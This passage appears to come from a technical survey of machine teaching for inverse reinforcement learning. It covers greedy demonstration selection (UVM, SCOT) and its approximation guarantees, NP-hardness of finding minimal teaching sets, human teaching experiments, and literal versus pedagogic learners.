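*Near-Optimally Teaching the Crowd to Classify* (Singla, Bogunovic and colleagues, 2014) presents an algorithm for teaching classification to within an acceptable error rate ε. The teacher greedily chooses examples that make wrong hypotheses less likely, weighting each hypothesis by its error rate. An example that rules out one badly wrong hypothesis can therefore be more useful than one that rules out several nearly correct ones. If the learner initially assigns probability p to the correct hypothesis, the algorithm needs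 at most log(1/(pε)) times the minimum number of examples for the stricter tolerance pε/2. For p = 0.01 and ε = 0.1, that is about 7 times the minimum for a tolerance of 0.0005.

UVM could use the same idea by counting each sampled weight vector in proportion to its policy loss. This would deal with the mismatch between volume and loss, but the teacher would have to solve a planning problem for every sample and would still have too few samples when the task has many features.

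### What greedy selection guarantees

Both algorithms are greedy, meaning that they take the best next demonstration without looking further ahead. Cakmak and Lopes prove a guarantee for UVM with a fixed number of demonstrations, k. If the best k demonstrations remove a certain volume, then k greedy ones remove at least 1 − 1/e of it, or about 63%. (They state the result for the negative of the remaining volume, but for a negative number the inequality would require the greedy set to do better than the best one. It holds for the volume removed, provided that the volumes are accurate.)

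The proof uses the fact that a demonstration never removes more volume when added later than when added earlier. At any step, adding the best k demonstrations to the greedy set would close the gap in removed volume between the greedy set and the best set, so at least one of them would close at least 1/k of it on its own. The greedy choice does at least as well. After k steps, the remaining gap is at most (1 − 1/k)ᵏ of the original, which is less than 1/e.

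This is a weak guarantee for teaching. If the best k demonstrations remove 95% of the box, greedy selection is guaranteed to remove only 60%, so it could leave eight times as much volume.

Brown and Niekum apply the same factor to SCOT and mistakenly state that it is a (1 − 1/e)-approximation to the minimum number of demonstrations. Taken literally, a factor below 1 would mean that SCOT uses fewer demonstrations than the minimum. SCOT is also not guaranteed to need at most 1/(1 − 1/e), or about 1.58, times the minimum, which may be what they meant.

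Suppose that a task has 30 binding constraints, and that demonstrations A and B each supply a different 15, so that together they are a complete teaching set. Four other demonstrations draw equally on A's constraints and B's without overlapping each other: C supplies 16, D supplies 8, E supplies 4 and F supplies 2. SCOT starts with C, because 16 is more than 15. A and B now have only 7 new constraints each, so it takes D, and for the same reason it goes on to E and F. It ends up with four demonstrations when two would have been enough. Extending the pattern makes the ratio as large as one likes. (Three features are enough to build such a task, if each demonstration is a single choice among many actions that end the episode in cells with suitable features.)

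The set-cover literature treats these as different problems. Feige's *Approximation Thresholds for Combinatorial Optimization Problems* lists both, with the same greedy rule for each. The rule's approximation factor is 1 − 1/e for covering as many items as possible with a fixed number of sets, and ln n, up to smaller terms, for covering all n items with as few sets as possible. Brown and Niekum support their claim by citing a paper by Nemhauser, Wolsey and Fisher, which is the source of the fixed-budget result, and another by Wolsey alone. *Lower Bound on the Greedy Approximation Ratio for Adaptive Submodular Cover* (2024) reports that Wolsey's paper proved a factor of 1 + ln Q, where Q is the number of items in the case of set cover, and that no efficient algorithm can do substantially better in general unless P = NP.

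A slightly sharper bound depends on d, the largest number of binding constraints that any one demonstration supplies. SCOT needs at most H(d) times the minimum, where

H(d) = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/d.

To see why, suppose each demonstration SCOT chooses has a weight of 1, split equally among the constraints it newly covers. Suppose also that a demonstration in the smallest teaching set supplies d constraints. When SCOT covers the first of these, it could have chosen this demonstration and covered all d, so its choice covers at least d, and the first constraint's share is at most 1/d. The next constraint's share is at most 1/(d − 1), and so on up to 1 for the last. The shares for each demonstration in the smallest set therefore add up to at most H(d). Essmann, Nipkow and colleagues (2021) checked a proof of this bound by computer in *Verified Approximation Algorithms*.

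The bound also holds when demonstrations have different weights because some are more expensive or dangerous than others, which Brown and Niekum mention as an extension. The greedy rule then has to pick the demonstration that adds the most new constraints per unit of weight. *New Greedy Heuristics For Set Cover and Set Packing* (2013) describes cases with unequal weights in which the rule comes arbitrarily close to the bound.

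For single state-action pairs, the corrected guarantee is quite good. With four possible moves, a pair supplies at most three constraints, so the factor is at most H(3), or about 1.83. SCOT averaged 17.2 pairs on the 9-by-9 grids, so the smallest cover of the constraints on its list averaged between 9.4 and 17.2 pairs. With only 81 cells, a standard integer-programming solver could probably have found the exact number. The guarantee is weaker for trajectories because a long one may supply many more constraints. If one supplies 30, the factor is about 4.

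Bharti and colleagues reach a similar result for their behaviour-cloning learner, but they give the factor as log(|A| − 1), where |A| is the number of actions. With two actions this would be zero, which is impossible; the correct factor is H(1) = 1. Greedy selection can do much better than its worst case. On a family of artificial tasks where the minimum size of a teaching set is known, their algorithm found a smallest set every time.

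### Ties and the count of constraints

SCOT copes with ties better than UVM does, because a region with no volume still has constraints to cover. But ties can make the list of binding constraints ambiguous. Suppose that the grey cell in the six-cell grid has a weight of exactly −2.539, so that "down" and "left" from the top-right cell are equally good, and the teacher chooses each half the time. The two moves give opposite inequalities,

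2.539w₀ − w₁ ≥ 0 and 2.539w₀ − w₁ ≤ 0,

and the class collapses from a wedge to a single ray, through (−1, −2.539).

On the line where w₁ = 2.539w₀, each of the other seven inequalities in the grid reduces to w₀ ≤ 0. For example, w₀ − w₁ ≥ 0 becomes −1.539w₀ ≥ 0. So any one of the seven is enough to complete the description of the ray, and the linear program keeps whichever it tests last.

The pairs "down" and "left" from the top-right cell supply both of the opposite inequalities and two of the seven others, so these two pairs always teach the whole class. If the program has kept one of those two from the seven, SCOT returns two pairs. If it has kept one of the other five, SCOT treats it as uncovered and adds a third pair, even though the first two already supply an equivalent inequality. The measured difficulty of the task is therefore 2 or 3, depending on the order in which the program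 tested the inequalities. Projecting all the inequalities onto the line before comparing them would make the seven identical and fix this.

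## What makes a task need many demonstrations

SCOT stops once its demonstrations supply every binding constraint, so the number a task needs depends on how many binding constraints it has and how many of them one demonstration can supply. If a demonstration is a single state-action pair and there are A actions, the pair compares the teacher's action with A − 1 others and supplies at most A − 1 binding constraints. Suppose the task has F binding constraints and no two actions tie. Then

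F/(A − 1) ≤ teaching dimension ≤ F.

The upper limit holds because one pair for each constraint is always enough. In the six-cell grid, F = 2 and A = 4, so the lower and upper limits are 2/3 and 2, and the teaching dimension is 1. On the random 9-by-9 grids, SCOT averaged 17.2 pairs, and each pair added one to three constraints, so a grid's list had between 17.2 and 51.5 constraints on average.

F is the number of comparisons that a learner could individually get wrong while getting all the rest right. A task with thousands of decisions can therefore be easier to teach than one with a few dozen, if most of the thousands follow from a few but each of the few dozen could go wrong independently.

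With two features, the equivalence class is a wedge with at most two edges, so F is at most 2, and two pairs are enough for any task without ties, however large its map. With three features, the class is a cone in space, like a pyramid with its tip at zero. A flat slice through it is a polygon, which can have any number of sides, so there is no limit on F. The minimum also rises with the number of features. With k features, F is at least k, unless some change in the weights makes no difference to any comparison. This may partly explain why SCOT chose more demonstrations as Brown and Niekum added features to a grid of fixed size.

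The lower limit assumes exact teaching of a learner that may choose any weights that fit the demonstrations. A teacher who knows how the learner chooses among those weights can sometimes use fewer demonstrations. Bharti, Wright and colleagues illustrate this in *On the Complexity of Teaching a Family of Linear Behavior Cloning Learners* with a linear support vector machine, which picks the weights with the widest margin. Two examples are enough to teach it, whatever the number of features, but the same two may fail to teach another learner.

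### Two tasks with opposite sizes

Bharti and colleagues devised two tasks that show that the number of states matters little. Their behaviour-cloning learner scores each action by a weighted sum of the action's features in the current state and takes the highest-scoring one. The geometry is the same as before, except that an action's features replace its feature counts.

In "pick the right diamond", the learner sees a board with six slots. Each slot is empty or holds one of four kinds of diamond, which differ in their number of edges. The rule is to take the diamond with the most edges, or the rightmost of them if several tie for the most. There are 5⁶ − 1 = 15,624 boards, since the board is never completely empty. The learner uses two features, the slot's number and the diamond's number of edges, so

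score = w₁ × slot + w₂ × edges.

If two diamonds tie for the most edges, the one further right is the correct choice, so w₁ > 0. One extra edge must also outweigh any difference in position. The hardest case is a diamond in slot 1 against one in slot 6 with one edge fewer, which gives w₂ > 5w₁. Every other comparison follows from these two constraints. No single board can give both, because the second requires the diamond in slot 1 to be the correct choice, while the first requires the correct choice to have a tied diamond to its left. The teaching dimension is therefore exactly 2. With 12 slots there are about 244 million boards and the second constraint becomes w₂ > 11w₁, but two demonstrations are still enough.

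The number of demonstrations needed here depends largely on the choice of features. If the learner instead had a separate weight for each kind of diamond in each slot, 24 in all, and gave empty slots a score of zero, the rule would be a ranking of 24 items. The teacher would have to show each item beating the one directly below it, and the lowest item beating an empty slot. Each board has only one winner, so it can supply only one of these 24 constraints. The same game and boards would therefore need 24 demonstrations instead of two.

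The "polygon tower" has very few states. They are numbered from 2 to n, there are n + 1 actions, and the last action is the right one in every state. The learner has three features. In state s, comparing the right action with action a gives a constraint on the weights in the direction

(cos(2πa/s), sin(2πa/s), 1).

Each direction corresponds to a point on a circle, a/s of the way round. State 4, for example, gives the points at 0, 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4 of a turn. Because all the points lie on a circle, each is a corner of the shape they enclose, so none of the constraints follows from the others.

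State 6 supplies every point that states 2 and 3 supply, so a teacher who shows state 6 can leave those two out. But the point at 1/s of a turn comes only from state s and its multiples, so the teacher must show every state that divides no other state, meaning every state above n/2. The paper's proposition mistakenly reverses this condition and lists the states that no other state divides, which would be the prime numbers, but its proof is correct. For n = 44, there are 43 states and 604 binding constraints, and the smallest teaching set has 22 pairs. The lower limit F/(A − 1) is only 14, because the states' constraints overlap.

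The policy always takes the same action, so it is very simple to describe. It is hard to teach because the learner does not know this in advance, and the three features allow policies that take a different action in only one state.

A task with 15,624 states can need two demonstrations, while one with 43 states can need 22. The number of states is a good guide to the number of demonstrations only if the learner cannot generalise from one state to another. *The Sample Complexity of Teaching-by-Reinforcement on Q-Learning* (Zhang, Bharti and colleagues, 2020) studies such a learner, which learns from rewards and keeps a separate estimate for each action in each state. In the worst case, even a teacher who can put the learner in any state, choose its action and set the reward needs as many lessons as there are states.

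Both tasks above are artificial, but the later paper by Bharti and colleagues includes a more realistic one. The learner adds blocks of code to a program that steers a turtle through a maze. A 5-by-5 maze has 2,400 possible starting positions and five kinds of block, including two that repeat a forward move. Five demonstrations, one for each kind of block, were enough.

### Finding the smallest set is NP-hard

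Even a teacher with a full list of the constraints may have no quick way to find the smallest teaching set. Brown and Niekum showed how to turn the teaching problem into set cover, which is NP-hard, so an algorithm that solved every case of set cover efficiently would prove that P = NP. This doesn't prove that teaching is hard, because easy problems can also be turned into set cover. A proof of hardness has to turn every set cover problem into a teaching problem.

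Bharti and colleagues do this for their behaviour-cloning learner. Given m items and a collection of sets, they build a teaching task as follows:

1. Give item k the direction (cos(2πk/m), sin(2πk/m), 10).
2. Create one state for each set.
3. Choose the features of the actions in that state so that comparing the right action with the others gives the directions of the items in the set. If there are more actions than the set requires, repeat one of its directions.

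As in the polygon tower, the directions lie around a circle, so every constraint is binding. A group of states teaches the policy exactly when the corresponding sets cover all the items. Finding the smallest teaching set would therefore also find the smallest cover. (The paper divides the circle by the number of sets instead of the number of items. If there are more items than sets, some items then share a direction and the construction fails. Dividing by m fixes this.)

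With two actions the problem is easy, because each state-action pair supplies one constraint and the teacher needs one pair for each constraint. The later paper describes the problem as NP-hard in general with more than two actions, but it is still easy with exactly three. Each pair then supplies at most two constraints, so one can draw the constraints as dots and each state as a line that joins two of them. To touch every dot with as few lines as possible, one can efficiently find the largest set of lines that share no dots, then add one line for each dot left over. The problem becomes hard at four actions, the number of moves in an ordinary grid, because a pair can then supply three constraints.

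The proof carries over to reward inference with a small change. Let x(s, a) be the features that the behaviour-cloning learner sees for action a in state s. Create a cell with those features, let action a lead from s to that cell, and end the episode there. If the reward depends on the cells, the feature counts are

μ(s, a) = φ(s) + γx(s, a).

The difference between two actions is γ(x(s, a) − x(s, b)). The features of the starting state cancel, and γ is positive, so a reward learner infers the same inequalities as the behaviour-cloning learner. The smallest set that teaches the equivalence class is therefore the same size, and finding it is just as hard. Each episode contains one decision, so counting pairs gives the same total as counting trajectories.

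This hardness does not depend on sequential decisions, since it appears even in tasks where the agent makes a single choice and stops, with only three features and four actions. It is also a worst-case result. The polygon towers have the same circular geometry, but they are the artificial tasks on which greedy selection always found a smallest set.

### What sequence adds

When an agent makes one choice and stops, and each cell it can choose has a single colour, the choice shows only that one colour is at least as good as another. With eight colours that all differ in value, such choices can produce at most 16 binding constraints. This maximum occurs when four of the colours are each worth more than all of the other four, and the teacher never has to choose between two colours in the same group. If every pair of colours appears together in some choice, there are only seven binding constraints,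 because each colour only needs to be compared with the next most valuable one.

In a longer task the agent chooses between routes with different mixtures of colours. In the six-cell grid, for example, one choice was between three white cells and one grey cell. Different distances and discount factors give different mixtures of the same colours, which is how random grids with eight colours could have at least 17.2 constraints on average, more than one-colour choices could produce. Larian and colleagues note that the layout also limits which of these constraints a teacher can supply.

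A demonstration of a longer task can also supply more constraints, up to H(A − 1) for a trajectory with H decisions. If the teacher counts trajectories, the lower limit therefore falls to F/(H(A − 1)). On a grid with four moves, a 20-step trajectory can supply up to 60 constraints. The actual reduction is usually smaller because the teacher chooses only where the trajectory starts, and the policy decides the rest. Trajectories towards the same goal also tend to merge, after which the second adds no new constraints. In the six-cell grid, even the best trajectory adds no constraints beyond those from its first pair.

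In a sequential task, informative states can also be hard to reach. The count so far assumes that the teacher can start anywhere, but Bharti and colleagues acknowledge that a real teacher may have to travel to a state before demonstrating there. In *Dynamic Teaching in Sequential Decision Making Environments*, Walsh and Goschin prove that finding the shortest lesson for such a teacher is NP-hard, by an argument based on the travelling salesman problem instead of set cover. In it, the teacher works on a map of cities, with each road divided into unit steps. The learner knows that the reward is zero on the roads but not what it is in the cities. The teacher therefore has to visit every city, and the only difficulty is finding the order that gives the shortest route.

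That result does not apply directly to IRL, because Walsh and Goschin's learner observes the rewards and their teacher may take any route. A teacher who demonstrates optimal behaviour can choose only where to start. But optimal demonstrations can leave out difficult situations. In Walsh and Goschin's billiards example, a good player sets up each shot so that the next one is easy, and someone who watches only good play will rarely see a difficult shot.

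Zhang and colleagues are more optimistic about demonstrations. They write that the problem of exploration "virtually disappears" in teaching by demonstration, because the optimal policy visits all important states. When the learner chooses the actions instead, and the teacher has to obey the transition rules, the number of lessons can grow exponentially with the distance to the most remote state. For example, if the learner takes a random action 10% of the time and one wrong action ends the attempt, it reaches a state 50 steps away in only about 0.5% of attempts, so the teacher must wait about 194 attempts per visit.

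The claim that the number of demonstrations needed grows exponentially is correct, since a demonstrating teacher does not take random actions. But the states that matter for good performance are not always the ones that reveal the reward. In billiards, for example, playing optimally means avoiding the states that reveal it.

### Starting where two routes nearly tie

The four navigation tasks of Cakmak and Lopes show which demonstrations an algorithm picks when it can start them anywhere. Tasks 1 and 2 use a map with two kinds of terrain and a goal in one corner. In Task 1 both terrains carry the same penalty, so the best route is the shortest. In Task 2 the penalty for dark terrain is ten times that for light terrain, so a longer route over light cells can be better than a shorter one over dark cells. Tasks 3 and 4 use a map with a star goal in one corner and a diamond goal in another. The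 goals are worth the same in Task 3, but the diamond is worth twice as much as the star in Task 4.

For Task 1, the algorithm started the trajectory at the farthest cell from which both routes to the goal were equally long. For Task 2, it moved the start to the point where the extra length of the light route almost cancelled out the extra penalty for taking the dark one. The Task 1 start would have been less informative in Task 2, because the teacher could also have made the same choice if both terrains had equal penalties.

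For example, suppose there is no discounting and the teacher can cross 4 dark cells or go around through 12 light ones. If the teacher goes around, the penalty for a dark cell must be at least three times the penalty for a light one. If the teacher still goes around when that takes 36 light cells, the ratio must be at least nine, which makes the first choice redundant. If the teacher crosses the dark cells when going around would take 44 light ones, the ratio is at most 11. For a trade-off between two terrains, the binding constraints therefore come from the choices whose break-even ratios are closest to the teacher's actual ratio, one on each side.

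The same idea can be made exact for any number of features. The boundary of an inequality passes the teacher's weights at a distance of

(gap between the two Q-values) / (length of the difference in feature counts).

In the top-right cell of the six-cell grid with weights (−1, −4), the gap between "down" and "left" is 1.31 and the difference in feature counts has a length of 2.46, so the boundary is 0.54 away from the teacher's weights. In the bottom-middle cell, the gap between "left" and "up" is 2.70 and the length is 1.27, so the boundary is 2.12 away. The choice in the top-right cell therefore rules out many more of the nearby alternative weights.

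The two routes must be nearly equal and also differ in the features that the learner has to compare. In the bottom-left cell, "up" beats walking into the wall by only 0.81, but both options involve only white cells, so the learner learns nothing about grey from the choice.

In Task 3 the best starts were near the midpoint between the goals. One trajectory was not enough, because the learner could explain a walk to the star by assuming the teacher disliked the diamond. In Task 4 the point of balance moved. It should move away from the more valuable goal, since that goal attracts the agent from farther away, but Cakmak and Lopes write that it moved towards that goal.

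Cakmak and Lopes measured the savings over random starts (about 16-fold with one goal and 8-fold with two) by training an IRL learner on each kind of trajectory. They recorded how much of the space of weights remained and what percentage of actions the learner got right. (Human teachers without guidance seldom found the best starts either.)

The chosen set was larger in Tasks 3 and 4, which reduces the ratio, so the smaller ratio does not mean that two goals are easier to learn about. If the larger set contained two trajectories, random teaching took about 16 demonstrations in all four tasks.

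Cakmak and Lopes also observed that learning was harder in Tasks 2 and 4, where the weights are less balanced. But the algorithm chose a single trajectory for each of Tasks 1 and 2, so the size of the teaching set does not reflect this difference in difficulty.

### Large teaching sets and rare demonstrations

A task can be hard to teach because it needs many demonstrations, or because it needs only a few but a teacher is unlikely to give them by chance. The table below gives an exact comparison of the examples so far. Its last column is the average number of state-action pairs a teacher would need if they drew states at random, with repeats, until the pairs formed a complete teaching set. The diamonds have three, four, five or six edges.

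| Task | States with a decision | Smallest teaching set | Random pairs needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-cell grid | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Diamond game, 6 slots, 2 features | 15,624 | 2 | 44 |
| Diamond game, 12 slots, 2 features | 244,140,624 | 2 | 220 |
| Polygon tower, n = 44 | 43 | 22 | 159 |
| Diamond game, 6 slots, 24 features | 15,624 | 24 | about 25,000 |

In the six-slot game with two features, about half of all boards show that ties go to the right. Only 353 boards show that one extra edge outweighs five slots, and a random teacher needs most of its 44 draws to find one. With 12 slots, the fraction of suitable boards is about a fifth as large. The teaching set stays the same size, but a random teacher needs five times as many demonstrations.

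The two measures can also rank tasks differently. The polygon tower needs 11 times as many chosen demonstrations as the 12-slot game but fewer random ones, because it has only 43 states, 22 of which must be shown. The diamond game, which has 24 features, needs many demonstrations of both kinds. One of its 24 constraints comes from only one board, which has a triangle in slot 1 and nothing else.

Rarity is also different from how hard it is to compute the smallest set. An algorithm that knows the rule can find the two boards of the diamond game almost immediately, even though random play would rarely produce one of them. In the NP-hard cases, the teacher may easily find demonstrations that cover everything but still be unable to tell whether a smaller set would be enough.

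Brown and Niekum's "intrinsic teaching difficulty" measures only the size of the teaching set, while the learning curves of Cakmak and Lopes also reflect how rare the useful demonstrations are. Only the size matters for a teacher who knows the reward and can start demonstrations anywhere. Rarity also matters for a learner that has only recordings of ordinary behaviour. Such a learner may do even worse than it would with random starts if skilled behaviour avoids choices between nearly equal options, as it does in billiards.

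## Human teachers, and learners who know they are being taught

A teacher who knows the reward can start a demonstration anywhere, but has to work out the best place to start. UVM and SCOT do this by calculating which rewards each demonstration rules out. People have to rely on intuition, and Cakmak and Lopes tested how well that works by asking 80 people to teach one of their four navigation tasks.

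### How close people come to the best demonstrations

Cakmak and Lopes recruited participants online and told them that a robot was going on a mission to another planet and had to learn to cross the terrain. When participants clicked on a square, the program drew the optimal route from it, and they could submit that route or try another square. Every route was therefore optimal, and participants chose only where it started and, in the two tasks with two goals, how many routes to give. Each person earned $0.25, with a $4 prize for whoever trained the best learner with the fewest examples.

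Half of the human teachers were told only to choose the most informative paths. The other half also read a short explanation, the same for every task, of what makes a path informative. According to the explanation, a path should show all types of terrain and a choice between several good options, and it teaches less if the alternatives are "obviously bad". Ten people taught each task under each condition.

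| Task | Optimal teachers, unguided | Optimal teachers, guided | Uncertainty left, unguided | Uncertainty left, guided | Uncertainty left by best set | p-value for uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 0 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 0.54 | 0.30 | 0.0006 | below 0.05 |
| 3 | 2 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 0.23 | 0.11 | 0.035 | 0.07 |
| 4 | 0 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 0.39 | 0.24 | 0.027 | 0.06 |

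The uncertainty is the share of the box of possible weights that the demonstrations do not rule out. Guidance lowered the average uncertainty in all four tasks, but the difference is statistically significant only in Task 2. (The paper's text has Task 3, which contradicts its table.) The number of teachers who found an optimal set is clearer evidence, with 17 of the 40 guided teachers finding one, compared with only 5 of the 40 unguided ones. If guidance had no effect, a gap this large would arise by chance about 0.5% of the time.

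Even with guidance, most people were far from optimal. In Task 2 they left, on average, 500 times as much of the box as the best trajectory does. Four people chose the best trajectory, and the other six left about half the box each. Three of those six at least started in the bottom-left corner, where the robot has to choose between a long light route and a short dark one. Cakmak and Lopes compared the teachers by remaining uncertainty, not by policy loss, so it is unclear how badly the resulting robots would have behaved.

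Some people assumed that the longest path would teach the most. Others started very close to the goal, where few choices remain. In Task 4 some tried to include obstacles, although a detour forced by an obstacle reveals no preference. In the tasks with two goals, some gave too few demonstrations. The unguided people who succeeded seem to have understood what they were doing. One explained, "I tried to involve as many crossroads as possible".

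Cakmak and Thomaz (2014), in *Eliciting good teaching from humans for machine learners*, found the same pattern in four experiments on classification. In one kind of task, people taught a rule such as "red and square" when objects also differed in other ways. The best strategy is to show two positive examples that differ in every irrelevant feature, then one negative example for each relevant feature, with only that feature changed. If two of six features matter, this takes four examples. People often did not teach optimally on their own, but did better with instructions. Cakmak and Thomaz suggest that people's teaching suits human learners, so there is no reason to expect it to suit an arbitrary algorithm. They therefore write their instructions for a particular learner, though the same instructions work for any concept.

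### Showing and doing

People who demonstrate a task freely can also change the route itself to make their aim clearer. Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016), in *Showing versus Doing*, model this in three steps:

1. Someone who is only doing the task takes each action with a probability proportional to exp(Q/τ), where Q is its optimal Q-value. If τ is small, they almost always take the best action.
2. An observer who sees a trajectory j uses Bayes' rule to work out the probability of each possible reward R, assuming that the person is only doing the task.
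3. Someone who is showing the task chooses j with a probability proportional to P(R | j)^α, where P(R | j) is the probability that this observer would give to the true reward.

If α = 0, the teacher chooses trajectories at random. If α = 1, the teacher chooses them in proportion to how well they convey the reward, and if α is very large, the teacher always chooses the clearest one.

Ho and colleagues prove that showing a task and doing it can differ even when every route reaches a goal. Suppose an agent starts in the bottom-middle cell of a grid with three columns and two rows, and the goal is in one of the two top corners. If the goal is the top-left corner, the agent can reach it in two steps by going up and then left, or left and then up. Someone who is only doing the task has no reason to prefer either route. Someone showing where the goal is has a reason to go left first, because up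 is also a good first move towards the top-right corner.

Suppose a doer takes one of the best moves 90% of the time and another move the other 10%. An observer who sees "left, up" gives the top-left goal a probability of 99.6%, compared with 96.4% after "up, left". If the teacher considers only the four two-step routes to a goal and α = 1, they choose the clearer route 50% of the time, the less clear route 48% of the time, and a route to the wrong goal 2% of the time. With α = 20, the split between the two correct routes is 66% to 34%. The model therefore predicts only a weak preference for the clearer route unless α is large, because arriving at a goal already reveals which goal was intended.

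In an experiment with 59 participants and three possible goals, people changed their routes when they had to show a partner where the goal was. Half the participants had this task, and the other half only had to reach the goal. For each of the two goals where the model predicts a difference, the showing group took the clearer route an average of 1.82 times out of a possible three, compared with 1.05 for the other group. The showing group also swerved more often on the way to the third goal, which the model did not predict.

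The other experiment, with 58 participants, was about reward features. Orange, purple and cyan tiles could each be safe (0 points) or dangerous (−2 points), which gives eight possible rewards. The doers earned points for their own route to a goal. The showers also received the points that another person would earn after watching them. The showers visited a greater variety of safe colours and went back and forth between safe tiles, averaging 1.38 revisits compared with 0.10 for the doers. Both groups earned about the same number of points for their own routes.

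Extra steps carried no penalty in this game, so teachers could demonstrate without losing reward. When they do carry a penalty, a teacher has to weigh clarity against lost reward. Ho, Littman and colleagues (2018) model this trade-off in *Effectively Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations* by giving the teacher the task's own reward plus κ times any increase in the observer's belief in the true reward. With κ = 10, for example, stepping on a dangerous tile is worthwhile only if it raises the observer's belief by more than 0.2.

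The 2016 experiment also tested whether showing helps a standard IRL algorithm, which assumes the demonstrator is only doing the task. The algorithm, Maximum Likelihood IRL, adjusts the weights to make the observed actions as probable as possible. Its weights were closer to the true ones when it learned from showing, whether the demonstrations came from people or the model.

Ho and colleagues may have helped the algorithm in that test by not allowing it to give positive weights to any tile except the goal. Suppose a goal worth 10 points is one step away, and the demonstrator first walks in a circle on safe tiles. A learner that assumes γ = 0.9 and treats every move as optimal would conclude that circling is as good as entering the goal. Each safe tile would then have to be worth 1 point, since 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10, when it is actually worth nothing. Maximum Likelihood IRL allows for some suboptimal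 moves, but without the restriction such loops could still have pulled its weights in the wrong direction.

### Learning from what the teacher left out

Brown and Niekum designed a learner that expects good teaching. Their algorithm, Bayesian Information-Optimal IRL (BIO-IRL), looks for a reward under which the demonstrations are both optimal and informative. The likelihood of a set of demonstrations D under a reward R is

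P(D | R) ∝ exp(−λ × gap(D, R)) × ∏ P(a | s, R).

The product on the right is the ordinary Bayesian IRL likelihood, which measures how close to optimal each demonstrated action is under R. The gap measures how far the demonstrations are from what a good teacher of R would have shown. For each candidate reward, the learner calculates it as follows:

1. Compute the optimal policy for R and the binding constraints of its equivalence class.
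2. Run SCOT for R and keep as many of its demonstrations as the learner actually received.
3. Score both sets of demonstrations by how closely the directions of their constraints match those of the binding constraints. A match counts as 1 if the directions are the same and 0 if they are opposite.
4. Take the absolute difference between the two average scores.

The parameter λ represents the learner's confidence that the demonstrations are informative. With λ = 0, BIO-IRL becomes ordinary Bayesian IRL.

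Brown and Niekum illustrate the idea with a chain of states in three colours. In a version with six cells in a row, the left end is orange, the right end is black and the four cells between them are white. The teacher starts in the third white cell from the left and walks right to black. The learner can tell that the agent goes right from there, but not where it would start going left. The agent might go left from the first two white cells, from only the first, or from neither, or it might even leave the orange cell for the black one. Ordinary Bayesian IRL gives all four policies the same likelihood, because the demonstrated moves are optimal under each.

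A BIO-IRL learner also considers where a teacher of each policy would have started. If the agent goes left from the first two white cells, the third is an ideal place to start, because going right from there shows that the agent prefers black two steps away to orange three steps away. But if the agent preferred black from everywhere, a good teacher would have started in the orange cell and walked the whole length. Under that policy, a walk from the third white cell would show only that black is better than white. The learner therefore favours the first policy, for which orange and black are equally good.

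The six-cell grid from earlier sections shows how strong such an inference can be. Suppose white has a weight of −1 and the learner knows that grey is either −4 or −2. The learner sees one state-action pair, "left" from the bottom-middle cell, which is optimal in both cases. If grey were −4, the teacher could have shown "down" from the top-right cell, which supplies both binding constraints. If grey is −2, the agent goes straight through grey from the top-right cell. "Left" from the bottom-middle cell then supplies one of that policy's two binding constraints, and no single pair supplies both.

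The gap is about 0.065 for −4. For −2 it is zero, if SCOT picks a pair from the bottom row first. With λ = 100, the learner considers −2 nearly 700 times as likely as −4. (SCOT could equally well pick the top-right pair first for −2. That pair has a lower score than the one the teacher gave, so the absolute difference would penalise the teacher for being too informative, and the learner would favour −4.)

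Brown and Niekum tested BIO-IRL on a simulated task in which a robot sorts balls into four bins at the corners of a table. A ball could start in any of 36 positions (the appendix describes a 6-by-6 grid, though the main text gives 25 positions). For each of 50 random rewards, SCOT chose the demonstrations and the learners received them one at a time. BIO-IRL learned more efficiently than ordinary Bayesian IRL, as measured by both wrong actions and policy loss.

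In that test the teacher used the algorithm that the learner assumed, so the result shows how much a learner can gain when its assumption about the teacher is exactly right. Brown and Niekum set λ to 100, which means that a gap of only 0.1 makes a reward about 22,000 times less likely. That setting places a lot of confidence in a human teacher, given how few of Cakmak and Lopes's participants chose the best demonstrations.

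### When the person was not teaching

Suppose grey is actually −4, and someone walks left from the bottom-middle cell only because they happened to be there. The BIO-IRL learner would still conclude that grey is −2, and would later cut through grey from the top-right cell. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) studies this kind of mistake. It calls a person literal if they simply act on the reward, and pedagogic if they choose actions to inform the robot. A literal robot assumes the person is literal, and a pedagogic robot assumes the person is teaching.

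In their example, a robot watches someone walk to a goal and has to infer whether walking on the grass is allowed. It already knows that walking on the pavement is allowed. If grass is allowed, a literal person is equally likely to use either, while a pedagogic person always walks on the grass to show that it is allowed. If the robot sees someone on the pavement, and both possibilities were equally likely beforehand, a literal robot gives a probability of 1/3 to grass being allowed, and a pedagogic robot gives it a probability of 0.

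To see what is at stake, suppose the robot can then cut across the grass itself. This gains it 1 if grass is allowed and loses it 0.4 if not, while staying on the pavement gives 0. For the literal robot, cutting across is worth it even after seeing someone on the pavement, since 1/3 − 0.4 × 2/3 is slightly above zero. The expected payoffs are:

| | Literal person | Pedagogic person |
|---|---|---|
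| Literal robot | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Pedagogic robot | 0.25 | 0.50 |

Milli and Dragan prove a ranking of the four combinations, allowing for ties. The pedagogic pair does best, followed by the literal robot with a pedagogic person, then the literal pair, and finally the pedagogic robot with a literal person. The proof has three steps. The pedagogic robot does at least as well as the literal one with a pedagogic person, because it is the best response to that person. A pedagogic person does at least as well as a literal one with a literal robot, by the definition of teaching. The literal robot does at least as well as the pedagogic one with a literal person.

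The literal robot therefore has the better worst case, but it is not necessarily the better choice on average. In the table, the pedagogic robot has the higher expected payoff when more than 20% of people teach. If the penalty for walking on forbidden grass were only 0.1, the threshold would be 80%. The theorem does not determine which mistake is worse in a given task, or how common teaching is.

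The stronger argument for the literal robot comes from a test in which Milli and Dragan gave both robots the human routes from the coloured-tile experiment and checked how often each identified the right reward out of eight. As expected, the pedagogic robot did worst when people were only doing the task. Even when people were trying to teach, it was slightly less accurate than the literal robot, though the difference was not significant. The pedagogic robot did better in simulations where the teachers followed the pedagogic model exactly, so the problem was that real teachers did not behave like the model.

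Part of the explanation is that people who are asked to teach don't always do it. The pedagogic model was the better fit for only 70% of those in the teaching condition. When Milli and Dragan simulated such a mixed population, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell by ten percentage points to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed. The pedagogic robot would still have been ahead, so people must also have departed from the model in other ways. A mixture of the two models predicted people's actions much better, but using it did not improve the robot's inferences.

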